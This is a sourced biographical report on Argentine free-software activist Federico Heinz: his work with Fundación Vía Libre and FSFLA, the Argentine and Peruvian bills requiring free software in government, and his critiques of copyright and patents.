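# Federico Heinz, Argentine free-software activist and co-founder of Fundación Vía Libre

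## Who is Federico Heinz, and what posts has he held?

Federico Heinz is an Argentine programmer who has campaigned for free software since the mid-1990s. In 2000 he co-founded Fundación Vía Libre, a non-profit in the city of Córdoba, and he was its president for years. He has also spoken in public for the GNU project, and in 2005 he became the first president of the Free Software Foundation Latin America (FSFLA). His public arguments are mostly about the software governments use, the reach of copyright and patents, and electronic voting.

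Free software (in Spanish, *software libre*) is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to these permissions, whatever the program's price. FSFLA counts copying and redistribution among the rights it defends. Programmers write software as source code, which a trained person can read. A computer usually runs a translated version, the binary, which is close to unreadable, so anyone who wants to check or change a program needs the source. The owner of proprietary software limits by licence what users may do and usually keeps the source code closed. Zanotti (2013), in *El software libre y el campo de producción cordobés*, a doctoral thesis on software production in Córdoba, also describes a difference in business model. Proprietary firms earn from licences or patents that restrict copying and use, while firms working with free software can charge for support, adaptation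 and maintenance.

The GNU project is the oldest organised attempt to replace all proprietary software. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, announced in 1983 that he would write a complete free operating system called GNU. The GNU Project's *GNU and Free Software Speakers*, a web page for people booking speakers, dates the launch to 1984. In October 1985 Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), and sister foundations followed in Europe, India and Latin America. Most users first used GNU's programs with Linux, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that other programmers wrote, so the movement calls the combination "GNU/Linux".

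### Training and the Córdoba scene

Little reliable information exists on Heinz's life before the foundation. The Org's *Federico Heinz*, a profile on a site that collects company staff charts, lists a computer science degree from the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba and thirty years in software development and Unix system administration. It also lists work for software companies in Germany and Argentina, consulting for the chain Supermercados Americanos, and projects ranging from device drivers (programs that let a computer control its hardware) to critical healthcare applications. The profile gives no dates for these jobs and no references. No first-hand source for the degree or the early jobs was found.

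O'Riordan (2006), who had just spent several days with Heinz, supports the general outline. In *IFSO Event*, an announcement of two talks in Dublin, O'Riordan described Heinz's background as software development and administration, mostly "on the implementation end", which meant getting systems running with existing free programs. The GNU speakers' page lists fluent German among Heinz's languages, which is consistent with a period of work in Germany but does not prove it.

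Córdoba's free-software community began as a mailing list for people who disliked proprietary systems and wanted to exchange advice about alternatives. In 1999 the subscribers formed GRULIC, the city's free-software user group and one of the first in Argentina. Its members ran "install fests", where volunteers installed free systems on visitors' computers, and demonstration days on particular technical problems. Zanotti's interviewees estimated that the list had some 800 subscribers, a few as far away as Cuba and Spain, though a small core did the organising. One interviewee remembered 30 or 40 messages a day at the list's height.

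### Founding Vía Libre

Vía Libre came out of this circle in 2000. According to Zanotti, a group close to GRULIC set it up because they wanted an organisation with legal personality, which a mailing list lacks. Such an organisation could join larger projects, manage money for free-software work and deal formally with the state, companies and community groups. The GNU speakers' page lists Heinz as a co-founder, but no source naming the others was found.

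Several members of the GRULIC user group worked on Vía Libre projects, including a discussion group called Proposición, which produced a free-software bill in the foundation's first year. Heinz later became known abroad largely for helping legislators with similar bills.

Over the following decade the foundation's work expanded well beyond software. It held meetings on patents, trademarks and the treaties behind them, joined debates on how to govern the internet, and opposed levies on storage devices. It published books under free licences, including *Argentina Copyleft* in 2010, and campaigned against electronic voting. In 2011 it became one of the Argentine affiliates of Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of licences for sharing texts, music and images.

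Heinz co-wrote a practical guide to choosing free software and applying it locally in Latin America and the Caribbean, which came out in 2007 as part of UNESCO's work. The same year he wrote about Argentina's software industry. According to Zanotti's summary, he was concerned that the country depended heavily on foreign technology while its own software firms paid little attention to local producers. He proposed steering part of the industry towards programs that would raise productivity in the rest of the economy, and argued that free tools would make this easier because other firms could adapt them.

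### Speaker for the GNU project

By the mid-2000s Heinz was also one of the GNU Project's official speakers. An older copy of the project's page lists eight speakers, including Stallman, and dates from about 2005, judging by another speaker's job at a law centre that opened that year. O'Riordan counted nine speakers in April 2006, and the current page has thirteen. The German author notes to *Argentina Copyleft*, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Autorinnen und Autoren*, therefore overstate Heinz's post when they call him "the" official spokesman. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is a political foundation close to the German Greens that worked with Vía Libre on several events and books.

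The role carries no power to make decisions for the project. Conference organisers looking for someone to represent GNU or the free-software movement consult the page and write to the speaker directly. A newcomer who wants to be listed should read the project's philosophical texts, practise on local audiences and send in a recording. The project then gives feedback and may add them. It lists people only for languages in which it has heard them speak, except that a good speech in a foreign language also qualifies them in their mother tongue. Heinz is listed for Spanish, English and German. His subjects are free software in general, its use in public administration and education, and its role in poor countries and in sustainable development.

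The page still listed him in 2022 or later. But his biography there has hardly changed since the older copy, so the entry is poor evidence that he still gives talks for the project.

### The year at FSFLA

Byfield (2005), in *Free Software Foundation Latin America Lays Groundwork*, reported that a committee of six had been working since November 2004 to set up a Latin American sister to the FSF, with help from the FSF and its European branch. The new organisation, FSFLA, launched on 23 November 2005 during a regional free-software conference in Rosario, Argentina. Its seven-member council chose Heinz as president, the Brazilian developer Alexandre Oliva as secretary and Beatriz Busaniche, a colleague of Heinz's at Vía Libre, as treasurer (FSFLA, 2005). The other members were Enrique Chaparro, Mario Bonilla, Fernanda Weiden and Juan José Ciarlante. Georg Greve, president of the FSF's European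 branch, welcomed FSFLA as the network's fourth member.

Heinz spent much of his presidency travelling. Within days of the launch he was in Mexico City for a week of meetings with officials, academics and social organisations, at the invitation of the Böll foundation's regional office. FSFLA reported that he lectured in Mexico again and in El Salvador in February 2006. In April he went to Dublin for the two talks that O'Riordan had arranged, one on public administration and one on education. FSFE's *Federico Heinz double presentation in Dublin, April 29th*, a blog post advertising the visit, described him as "almost completely unknown" in Europe but a key figure in Latin America for his work on free-software laws. FSFLA (2006) announced that he would represent it in Barcelona in June at a consultation on version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change a program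 on condition that they pass on the same rights with any copies they distribute.

The organisation's output that year was modest: translations, mailing lists for lawyers and public officials, a compilation of national laws, and a monthly newsletter. An editorial in the June newsletter urged "Linux user groups" to call themselves free-software groups. Members already welcomed questions about other free systems and turned away questions about proprietary ones, so they were choosing topics for their lists by freedom rather than by any technical feature. A group that had taught the public only that Linux was good would also have to start again if a legal challenge or a better kernel displaced Linux. The editorial is unsigned, and Heinz may or may not have written it.

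FSFLA's first real campaign began in Brazil on 15 October 2006 and opposed the program that Brazilians needed for their tax returns. It was called "Softwares Impostos", a pun on the Portuguese word for both "taxes" and "imposed". FSFLA (2006) argued from the constitution that nobody has to do anything unless a law requires it, and no law required taxpayers to use proprietary software. It also argued that the program favoured particular suppliers, although the administration must be impartial between them, because it ran only on Microsoft Windows or on one company's version of Java. Its third objection was that the tax authority kept the source code secret with no reason of state security to justify it. FSFLA asked people to write to Brazil's president, and in its newsletter it called on readers elsewhere to look for similar principles in their own countries' laws. Nothing published about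 the campaign shows what part, if any, Heinz had in designing it.

He remained active for FSFLA that autumn. In October he lectured in Mendoza with Busaniche and Ciarlante and sat on a panel about copyright and access to culture in Mar del Plata. All three planned to attend a conference in Buenos Aires in November, and then they left the board together. The farewell notice of 1 December 2006, in FSFLA's (2007) newsletter archive, attributes the departures to "work-related and personal reasons" and to other projects that needed their attention. No fuller explanation from Heinz was found.

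Accounts differ on how many council members left. A common version is that five left in 2006, including Chaparro and Bonilla. The December notice names only the other three, and in its New Year review FSFLA again wrote of losing three valuable members. In a 2007 interview, excerpted in Linux Today's *FSF Latin America Experiences Revival*, FSFLA said that most of the initial participants had moved on to other interests. That fits five departures out of seven better than three, so Chaparro and Bonilla may have left later or without an announcement.

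The loss came at a bad time for FSFLA, which had just begun recruiting national groups across the region because its volunteers came from only a few countries. It also was not yet a legal entity. The founders had planned to register it as an Argentine foundation early in 2006, but then concluded that this would prevent it from operating in other countries, especially Brazil, and had to rethink their bylaws. The New Year review describes the legal trouble and the departures as separate setbacks. Rebuilding started in late 2006, and Oliva stayed on the board.

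### Later posts, and the foundation after his presidency

Heinz continued at Vía Libre. No source found gives the date his presidency began or ended. The Böll foundation's author notes list him as founder and president in 2010, and Busaniche held the post by 2020. The Org lists him as president "for over a decade", so if he took office when Vía Libre was founded in 2000, he would have left after 2010.

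His later career was in industry. The Org lists him as a site reliability engineering manager at Google in the United Kingdom. That job, which involves keeping large online services running, would follow naturally from his decades of administering Unix systems. The profile does not place him in any team or office on Google's chart. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Federico Heinz* also puts him at Google's UK office, but the two sources may draw on the same information, and neither gives a date. The post is plausible, and no source found contradicts it, but none includes confirmation from Google or Heinz.

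Vía Libre now presents itself mainly as a human rights organisation. In *Fundación Vía Libre*, its page on the dataset-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, the foundation says it began with free software as a way to spread knowledge and support sustainable development. It then widened its mission to economic, social, cultural, civil and political rights wherever digital technology affects them. Its staff monitor public policy, run training and organise debates.

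The change started well before Busaniche's presidency. In 2013 Zanotti described defending rights in digital settings as central to the foundation's work, and cited its statements on privacy and its cooperation with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group that campaigns against surveillance. The campaign against electronic voting dates from the same period, and Heinz was still president for at least part of it.

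In recent years the foundation has applied this approach to artificial intelligence. It developed EDIA, a tool for finding stereotypes in Spanish language models, and published HESEIA, a dataset of sentences in Argentine Spanish for studying bias, under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt it on the same terms. No statement by Heinz himself on AI or automated decisions was found.

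## Why did he argue that governments must use free software, and what became of the bills?

Heinz's case rests more on control than on price. His shortest statement of it is *Public Administration Needs Free Software*, an essay in *The Wealth of the Commons*, a 2012 collection on shared resources. The essay starts from the difference between public and private bodies. Both try to use limited resources well, but a public body must answer to all of society for what it does, apart from a narrow set of security secrets.

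Public offices now depend on computers so heavily that a crash can stop a whole agency, so it matters who controls the machines. Heinz argues that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, whatever its owner wants, although most people assume that the owner is in control. Some programs block users from copying a song from one player to another or stop working after a set date, and some have deleted books that the owner of an e-book reader had paid for.

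Heinz writes that suppliers of proprietary programs often change their licence terms unilaterally, even retroactively, and get away with it because switching suppliers would cost their customers too much, a problem known as lock-in. An agency cannot hire a different firm to maintain the same program, so changing suppliers means replacing the program too. Foreign suppliers pose another risk, since their own country's intelligence agencies may press them to provide a means of surveillance or sabotage.

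Heinz concludes that a state needs programs that no single party controls. It must be able to get them from several sources, change them without a supplier's consent and choose who maintains them. Officials and the public must also be able to audit them. Free software licences allow all of this. He therefore calls the use of proprietary software in public administration "a fundamental betrayal of the public's trust".

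He had made the same case at greater length a decade earlier in *Razones por las que el Estado Debe Usar Software Libre* ("Reasons why the state must use free software") (Heinz, 2001), which named three risks to citizens' data: outsiders may read it, the state may lose access to it, and someone may alter it. A copy of the paper is on the website of another activist, Javier Smaldone, but the copyright line names only Heinz.

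The 2001 paper also explains how lock-in happens. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can exchange files. Once a supplier has a large share of the market, it can store those files in a secret format, so anyone who wants to read them reliably has to buy the same program. A new version with a new format then forces everyone to upgrade, including people who were happy with the old version.

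In one example from the paper, a child born in Germany to Argentine parents could be stateless, because at the time Germany granted citizenship by descent and Argentina by place of birth. Argentina would issue the child a passport, but the Federal Police's program had no option for "stateless", so the child was recorded as German. In Heinz's view, a defect in a program had in effect changed the law.

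### The objections, and a practical guide

According to the essay, some officials object that the free program lacks a feature they need, and others that a proprietary licence costs less at the outset than installing and adapting the free equivalent. Heinz calls these excuses for "a cowardly unwillingness to set responsible policies". He answers that someone can always add a missing feature, and that a low entry price means little if leaving later is prohibitively expensive. He also argues that governments should not put a price on principles of republican life.

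This dismisses the objections too quickly. Adding a feature takes money and time, and an office that pays pensions every month may have neither to spare. A system that fails also harms the citizens the office answers to, so the appeal to principle cannot settle how much delay or expense is acceptable. The 2001 paper was more candid in conceding that free programs did not exist for every need, and that users without one would have to develop it, pay someone to do so or wait.

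Heinz's argument about cost was stronger when he kept to local conditions. In Salon's *The free-software tango* (2003), a report from Vía Libre's office during Argentina's economic crisis, he said that studies of the total cost of running software did not apply in Argentina, because hardware was more expensive and skilled labour cheaper than in the United States. Free software moves spending from licences to labour, so it should do better where wages are low than where they are high. He thought the crisis had drawn attention to free software "for entirely the wrong reasons".

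*Guía Práctica sobre Software Libre* (da Rosa and Heinz, 2007), which he co-wrote for UNESCO, treats the difficulties of switching to free software more seriously. It is for people who have to choose and install programs, including teachers and staff at community computer centres. One chapter covers migration for small organisations, and another gives the case for free software in public administration.

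The guide gives five criteria for choosing a program:

- An active community of developers stands behind it.
- The distributions, which are ready-made collections of free software, include it.
- It is stable and mature.
- It does what users expect of a program of its kind, often judged against the proprietary program it would replace.
- It keeps improving in step with its field.

These tests are aids to judgement, and a program need not pass them all. The paper accepts, for instance, that some mature programs are reliable even though nobody is actively developing them.

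Office software is their main example of a gradual migration. An organisation first installs the free package OpenOffice on its existing Windows computers. Staff get used to it and gradually move their documents from Microsoft's formats to OpenDocument, an open standard. The organisation then replaces the operating system, one machine or department at a time. If some old files will not convert, it keeps one computer with the old program. Changing everything at once is faster but riskier, and needs more planning and committed, trained staff.

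The authors also advise organisations to train people beforehand, win over the existing computer staff and provide support afterwards. They expect fear of the unfamiliar to be one of the most common obstacles. These points are hard to reconcile with the essay, since an official who raises such problems may simply be planning properly.

### Does access to source code give control?

Heinz's best evidence for auditing is Interbase, a database that the American company Borland sold for years under a proprietary licence. After Borland published the source code in 2000, outside programmers found a back door, at least six years old, that let anyone who knew the secret manipulate customers' data. Borland's licence had forbidden customers to look for such a thing, but programmers could close the back door once the code was public.

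The case partly addresses the worry about administrations without expert staff, because one outsider's discovery protected every user, including those who could not read code. However, a small province's payroll program may not attract the skilled readers that a widely used database does. Access to the source makes an independent audit possible, but the state still has to make sure that one happens.

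His other example is weaker. Researchers found a second cryptographic key in Microsoft's Windows NT, and a later update revealed that it was labelled "NSA_KEY", after the US National Security Agency. Microsoft said the key was its own. Heinz admitted that nobody knew whether the agency could get into Windows, but argued that anyone holding confidential data had to assume it could. The episode shows why a buyer might want to inspect a program, though it does not establish that anyone was spying.

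The 2001 paper suggests getting quotes from several programmers for changes to a program and hiring the best value. That helps an office with no programmers, but the office still needs someone who can specify the work, judge the result and keep the altered program up to date. Without such a person, it may come to depend on its contractor much as it once depended on its supplier. It still has the advantage that another firm may lawfully take over the code.

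Heinz's argument is harder to apply to rented online services, which the essay does not discuss. The program runs on the supplier's computers, so even if the supplier publishes the source code, the agency cannot easily check that the published version is the one running, and it cannot change the running copy. The supplier also holds the data. If a computer obeys its program, an agency that wants control has to decide which program the computer runs, and a free licence alone does not let it do that on someone else's machine. The agency would have to run the service itself, or hire a host it could leave, taking its data and a working copy of the program with it.

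Heinz and his colleagues knew of similar gaps. The UNESCO guide warned about devices that block modified programs, and about services that work only from such devices. Moisset, a member of the Proposición discussion group, noted in *El papel de la comunidad como promotora del Software Libre* (2002) that full security would also require the hardware designs. Moisset called that problem equally important but set it aside because it was much harder to solve.

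### The Argentine bills

The bills were meant to turn this argument into a legal duty. Argentine copyright law did not cover software until November 1998. An industry association then began pursuing firms that used unlicensed copies, and according to a report excerpted by Linux Today, the government realised how much it would have to pay to license the programs it depended on.

At the end of 2000 the national deputy Marcelo Dragan introduced a bill on free software in the state. Moisset writes that Dragan came to the idea independently of Proposición, a group that had started a year earlier. Dragan then contacted Vía Libre, which put him in touch with Proposición. Its members found errors, omissions and vague wording in the bill, and exchanged several rounds of drafts with his office. Webster (2001) reported in *Slashdot* that by April 2001 the text allowed national bodies and majority state-owned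 companies to use "only" free programs.

Dragan (2004), in *Política de utilización de software libre por el Estado nacional*, is a later version of the bill, filed in 2002 and again in March 2004. It covered all three branches of government as well as decentralised agencies and state-controlled companies. All had to use free software exclusively, but the bill allowed for cases where no suitable free program existed:

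- If no proprietary program would do the job either and the state had to commission one, the result had to be free software.
- If the need was urgent and a proprietary program was available, the agency could apply for a permit, provided it stored its data in open formats.
- The permit could be permanent if the program lacked only the freedom to distribute modified versions.
- If a free alternative was at an advanced stage of development, the permit would lapse once that alternative was ready.
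- In other cases it expired after two years, and the agency could renew it only if the market still offered no satisfactory free program.

The government had to publish its reasons for each exception and, if the program would handle confidential or critical data, a report on the risks. Each agency's chief and its head of computing were jointly liable for compliance. Public universities could also get permits for research directly concerned with a proprietary program. The executive had 180 days to set the terms of the transition.

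The bill therefore dealt with missing features more carefully than Heinz's essay did. It let agencies buy what they urgently needed but required them to keep looking for a free replacement. But the personal liability was severe and could have made managers wary of even sensible exceptions.

The deputy Pablo Fontdevila proposed a milder bill. Published as the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de políticas de contratación de software en el sector público nacional* (2002), it gave preference to programs with open source code only when competing offers were otherwise equal. But it required suppliers to guarantee that at least two other companies' systems could read the state's files. For software made to order, the state would own the rights and receive the source code. The bill directly addressed lock-in through secret formats and left agencies free to buy proprietary programs. It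 would not have given them the ability to inspect or repair those programs, which was the other half of Heinz's case.

In *El Estado y el Software*, Smaldone (2003), who supported such laws, accused proprietary software companies of spreading fear and doubt about bills of this kind around the world. No record was found of a particular company lobbying against Dragan's bill. Moisset attributed the delays to "various political problems". Dragan had left Congress by the time of the 2004 filing, so a colleague had to reintroduce the text. No vote on it was found, and Argentina has not adopted a national requirement of this kind.

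Heinz's part in the drafting is fairly well documented, though mostly through his own account. He told the anthropologist Anita Chan that a few people on Proposición's mailing list "had hacked up some text" and brought it back for others to criticise, much as programmers develop free software together. Chan calls him a co-founder of the group in *Coding Free Software, Coding Free States*. Moisset describes the same process without naming him. Webster (2001), in *WIRED*, relayed a report that gave a key role to Diego Saravia, a professor active in one of the governing parties. The sources support calling Heinz one of several drafters, but they do not show which clauses he wrote.

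Even less is known about the bill that Senator Alberto Conde introduced in the province of Buenos Aires. Salon mentioned it in 2003 as the latest proposal to require free software in government, in a passage about the legislators Vía Libre was advising. This implies that the foundation helped with the bill, but doesn't show what Heinz himself contributed. No copy of the bill was found, nor any record of who opposed it or what became of it. Heinz told Salon that such bills had succeeded to the extent that they had put the subject up for discussion.

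### Villanueva and Microsoft

The best-known bill was Peruvian. In December 2001 the congressman Edgar Villanueva introduced Bill 1609, which required free software throughout the government except where no sufficiently developed program existed. It cited an official estimate that 90% of the software in Peruvian government use was pirated, and presented free software as the alternative to buying more licences, working with outdated programs or breaking the law. According to Moisset, the bill was based on the Argentine draft.

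Juan Alberto González, Microsoft's general manager in Peru, wrote to Villanueva on 25 March 2002 to object to the bill. According to Chan's summary, he argued that migration would cost the state enormous sums and that its systems might no longer work with those of private companies. He said local firms would lose productivity and jobs, and software makers would lose the incentive to create without protection for their intellectual property. He also argued that the bill violated the laws protecting free enterprise, and asked why agencies needed a law to make them adopt free software if it met the state's needs.

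Villanueva's ten-page answer of 8 April soon circulated in English under headings such as *Interesting correspondence in Peru*. He said the bill's main purpose was to secure citizens' access to public information, the permanence of public data and the safety of records people had entrusted to the state, not to save money. He also pointed out that everyone would remain free to make and sell proprietary software, since the bill governed only what the state used.

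That last point weakens González's claim about intellectual property. His question about the market is more serious. One reply, based on Heinz's account of lock-in, is that an agency that picks the cheapest program today may leave later costs to its successors and to the citizens who need its files. This justifies some rule about purchasing but doesn't show that the rule has to be a mandate, since a requirement for open formats like Fontdevila's would remove some of those costs. González's warning about migration costs also deserved an estimate for Peru, which a statement of principle could not supply.

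Some people in the free-software world had doubts about mandates too. Chan cites the policy analyst Tony Stanco, who wanted governments to create fair conditions for competition and let products win on merit. Richard Stallman said such laws were not the help the movement most needed. He would have preferred governments to stop obstructing free software with patents and bans on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions).

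Salon reported that Villanueva relied on Vía Libre's members to draft his letter. Chan calls it a collaboration between him and Proposición, while Moisset writes only that some members advised him. The letter ends with a request that the state protect the integrity, confidentiality and accessibility of citizens' information. Heinz's 2001 paper has the same three concerns, but so does Moisset's article, so the resemblance suggests the group's influence but can't show that Heinz was the writer. Heinz told Chan why the group stressed citizens' rights. Companies, he said, answer only to their shareholders. "We're all shareholders, though, in the state".

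In July 2002 Peru's president, Alejandro Toledo, met Bill Gates at Microsoft's headquarters and accepted a donation of $550,000, officially for a programme to connect Peruvian schools to the internet. Microsoft also promised to train some 6,000 teachers. Salon presents the gift as a response to the letter. Chan reports speculation by some commentators that it had ended the bill's chances.

Peru did not adopt the mandate. Its 2005 law on government software, Law 28612, required agencies to evaluate their options before acquiring software and to remain neutral between technologies, which was closer to what González had asked for. The letter had more success abroad. Volunteers translated it into more than a dozen languages, and a study funded by the European Commission took its advice to governments directly from the Peruvian bill. Heinz told Chan that the group had never expected such attention.

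### Laws that passed, and what governments use

Uruguay's parliament passed a free-software bill, Law 19.179, in December 2013, seven years after it was introduced. The law requires public bodies to provide information in at least one open format and to prefer free software when they buy licences. They may choose a proprietary program if they give reasons. This is stronger than Fontdevila's preference between equal offers and much weaker than Dragan's ban with temporary exceptions. The sources found for this report don't link Heinz to the law.

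According to Notife's news report *Del Frade pide que se reglamente la ley de software libre*, the Argentine province of Santa Fe passed a free-software law in 2004, but more than a decade later the deputy Carlos Del Frade was still asking the provincial government to issue the rules needed to apply it.

Some Argentine institutions switched to free software without a law requiring it. Vía Libre's staff helped migrate systems at the economy ministry, and administrators there and in other departments then began using free programs elsewhere. The devaluation of the peso had made it almost impossible for the University of La Rioja to renew its proprietary licences, so it turned to Vía Libre for a migration. Salon reported in 2003 that an internal dispute over the rector's plan to close the journalism school had stalled the project.

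It is unclear how much of the Argentine state has switched to free software. Moisset wrote in 2002 that most of it still used proprietary software, but that a visible and growing part had switched or was switching. He gave no percentage, and no later figure for the whole state was found.

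## What did he argue about copyright and patents?

Heinz wanted governments to refuse restrictive licences, which depend on copyright, and he thought copyright in its usual form suited software badly. He argued this in three essays for Busaniche's *Argentina Copyleft* (2010), a collection that Vía Libre published, and returned to the subject in an interview in April 2011.

Copyright gives the author of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it for a limited time. It covers a particular text, tune or program, so anyone may write a different program for the same task. A patent covers an invention, such as a new technique, and can stop even people who came up with it independently from using it. It usually lasts twenty years from the application, and in return the inventor has to publish a description. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone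 who distributes copies to pass on the same permissions.

### Argentina's copyright law

Argentina's constitution makes every author the "exclusive owner" of a work for as long as the law allows. Busaniche points out that the clause omits the purpose stated in the United States constitution, to promote science and the useful arts. Article 12 of Law 11.723, which dates from 1933, applies the ordinary rules of property to copyright. She objects that a work differs from land because the right to it expires and the author keeps some claims over it even after selling it. Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 24.870* (1997) sets the term at the author's life plus seventy years.

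Argentine copyright law had few exceptions when Heinz was writing. According to the introduction to *Argentina Copyleft!*, the German edition from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, it had none for libraries or education, and copying one's own CD to an MP3 player was an offence. After copyright expired, users no longer needed permission but still had to pay a fee. Most people broke the law without noticing, but a few got into serious trouble. Horacio Potel, a philosophy lecturer, faced criminal charges for putting texts by Heidegger and Derrida online, though the court dismissed the case.

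Article 1 of the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 11.723* lists computer programs, in both source and binary form, among written works. An amendment added them in 1998, but an earlier decree by the Presidencia de la Nación Argentina had already counted software as a work and described source code as mainly for human readers. According to *ley 11723 regimen de propiedad intelectual*, an annotated copy of the law, the amendment also gave employers the rights to programs their staff write at work, unless the parties agree otherwise by contract.

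### Programs as written works

Heinz begins *Software vs. Copyright* by describing the decision to put software under copyright as an arbitrary result of negotiations in the 1970s. He concedes that it rested on the sound observation that programmers use code to communicate algorithms to other people, much as composers use scores to communicate music. He argues that freedom of expression should therefore extend to code, and that the law should help programs spread.

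He prefers copyright to patents because copyright leaves others free to write their own programs to solve the same problem. He says that in the United States, someone could patent "using a program to solve problem X" and become the only person allowed to write such programs. This overstates what a patent does, since it covers the method described in its claims and rivals may look for a different one. The US Supreme Court also narrowed such patents in 2014, when it ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer is not enough to get a patent. Argentina's patent law does not treat programs as inventions.

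Heinz thinks copyright suits software poorly for two reasons. It lasts far too long, because by his estimate no program stays useful without changes for more than about five years. It also lets authors keep the work secret. The public grants an author a monopoly in exchange for the work, and anyone who buys a novel can study how the novelist wrote it. But a company can sell a program only in binary form and still have the full monopoly, so in Heinz's words the public "is swindled".

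His example is a few lines of code that print a square root. Written in C, they include comments explaining why negative numbers need separate treatment. Translated for a PC, the program becomes a list of sixteen large numbers, and other programmers can no longer learn from it. Keeping source code secret also makes plagiarism hard to detect, so a company can copy someone else's published code into its own closed program with little risk.

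Heinz suggests a separate regime for software, with much shorter terms and a duty to publish the source code. The duty to publish is better supported, because only the argument for shorter terms depends on programs aging quickly. Many old programs remain in use, and Heinz himself had complained of forced upgrades in his 2001 paper. Mandatory publication would mainly hurt companies that rely on secrecy to stop competitors from learning their methods, and Heinz does not consider in the essay whether they would then write less software.

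### Electronic books

In *De libros electrónicos, agua seca y otras quimeras* ("Of electronic books, dry water and other chimeras"), Heinz applies a similar argument to publishing. He distinguishes the work, which an author writes, from the book, which a publisher manufactures. For example, the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude* is a work, and the book is the printed paper that carries it. He argues that publishers sell the paper, which is why a hardback costs more than a paperback regardless of the quality of the writing.

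A digital text needs no paper and costs almost nothing to copy. Blind readers can have it read aloud, and researchers can search it automatically. Heinz claims that publishers responded by making texts scarce again. They encode files to open only on devices they control, which block copying, lending and any other use the publisher has not approved. The buyer gets less than with a paper book, which can be passed on to a friend and can outlast the company that printed it.

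Heinz's example was from 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles. Amazon explained that the supplier of that edition had no right to sell it, and refunded the buyers. This explanation does not answer Heinz's complaint about control, because a bookshop that had sold an unauthorised paperback could not have taken it back from people's homes.

He is less convincing on how authors would be paid. By the essay's own account, the main ingredient of a work is the author's time, and cheap copying does not pay for that. According to another chapter in Busaniche's collection, authors usually receive 10% of a book's price, which suggests that readers could pay much less without authors losing income. Someone would still have to collect the payment, and Heinz does not propose how.

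### Copyleft and building first

In the third essay, *Software Libre: la revolución constructiva* ("Free software: the constructive revolution"), Heinz asks how a movement that began with one programmer came to worry Microsoft. He answers that it built an alternative before trying to remove what already existed. He thinks a campaign that only denounced proprietary software or demanded a ban would have found no audience, because people are reluctant to give up fashionable tools even when those tools harm them. This argument is in tension with the bills he had helped to draft a decade earlier, although those would have applied only to the state.

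Developers who built in the open risked having a company take their free program and sell it under a restrictive licence. Stallman's solution was copyleft, which uses copyright to stop people from restricting others. Heinz gives it as his main example of the movement's ingenuity. He argues that companies that disliked the GNU General Public License hesitated to challenge it in court because winning might have weakened the copyright on their own products.

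Heinz also credits decentralisation. Anyone can start a project by publishing it, without asking permission. He admits that this wastes effort. The GNU system once had no graphical interface fit for ordinary users, and by 2010 it had at least five competing ones. But decentralisation also means that no company can buy or sue the movement out of existence. For example, after Oracle acquired OpenOffice, many of its developers left in 2010 and continued the work as LibreOffice. "Oracle thinks it is killing it, but it can't", Heinz told The Standard CIO in 2011.

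Copyleft complicates his proposal for shorter copyright, because its conditions last only as long as the copyright does. Stallman raised this problem in 2009, when Sweden's Pirate Party proposed a five-year term. After five years, free programs would enter the public domain and companies could use them in proprietary products, while the source code of proprietary programs would stay secret. Heinz also proposed a duty to publish source code, which would remove much of that imbalance, so the two parts of his proposal depend on each other. Copyleft also weakens his claim that free software shows copyright to be unnecessary, since some of the most important free software projects rely on copyright to stay free.

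### The 2011 interview

The Standard CIO interviewed Heinz for World Intellectual Property Day, which he renamed the "World Day of Corporate Abuse". He called "intellectual property" a deliberately loaded and harmful term. He said that in Argentine law it means only copyright, while patents belong to "industrial property". He could not think of any part of a computer that would count as a work under Law 11.723, but he overlooked the programs built into a computer's components, which Article 1 covers. His broader complaint has some merit, because using one name for such different rights makes it easy to defend one with arguments that apply only to another.

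The interviewer asked why people should pay a doctor but not for software. Heinz replied that he was happy to pay for a programmer's work, but not for "limited permission to use" a program. He would refuse a licence that left him at the supplier's mercy, even if it were free of charge. He gave the first two Humble Indie Bundles as an example of a fair deal. These collections of games ran on his preferred operating system, had no copy protection and earned their developers good money.

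The bundles show that people will pay for files they could easily copy, but they are a poor example of paying for free software because the games were proprietary when they went on sale. The makers of four games in the first bundle released their source code after sales passed a million dollars. Heinz in effect bought limited permission to use the other games, on terms he found reasonable.

### Are patents useless in electronics?

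Heinz told the magazine that patents were "practically useless" in digital electronics, since an invention is obsolete by the time the patent office approves it. He said that success depends on reaching the market first, and that a competitor who only copies will always be behind. In the same answer, he said that computers might be cheaper and better if Apple, Oracle and Microsoft did not use patents to bully others. The two statements are consistent only if patents do little to protect an inventor's profits but can still be used to threaten others.

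Research largely supports that combination. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing about how they profited from inventions. In most industries, companies put the least emphasis on patents and the most on secrecy and being first. They still applied for patents to block rivals, defend themselves against lawsuits and gain bargaining power. In semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, companies often used patents to force competitors to negotiate.

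In *The Patent Paradox Revisited*, Hall and Ziedonis (2001) looked at why semiconductor firms patented more and more while telling researchers they relied little on patents. They interviewed people in the industry and analysed the patents of 95 American firms from 1979 to 1995. After the United States strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, large manufacturers raced to build patent portfolios. The same change helped specialised design firms enter the market, which counts against Heinz. These firms own no factories, so they need some way to sell a design without losing control of it.

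*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) tested whether patents slow down later inventors, which the studies above do not show. The US appeals court for patent cases assigns judges at random, and some judges are more inclined than others to strike patents down, so chance partly decides which patents survive. When the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often on average. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs or chemicals, and it came from small firms building on patents that large firms had lost. Patents that reach an appeals court are unusual, and citations miss inventions that nobody patents, but this is still strong evidence that patents can hold back the industries Heinz was talking about.

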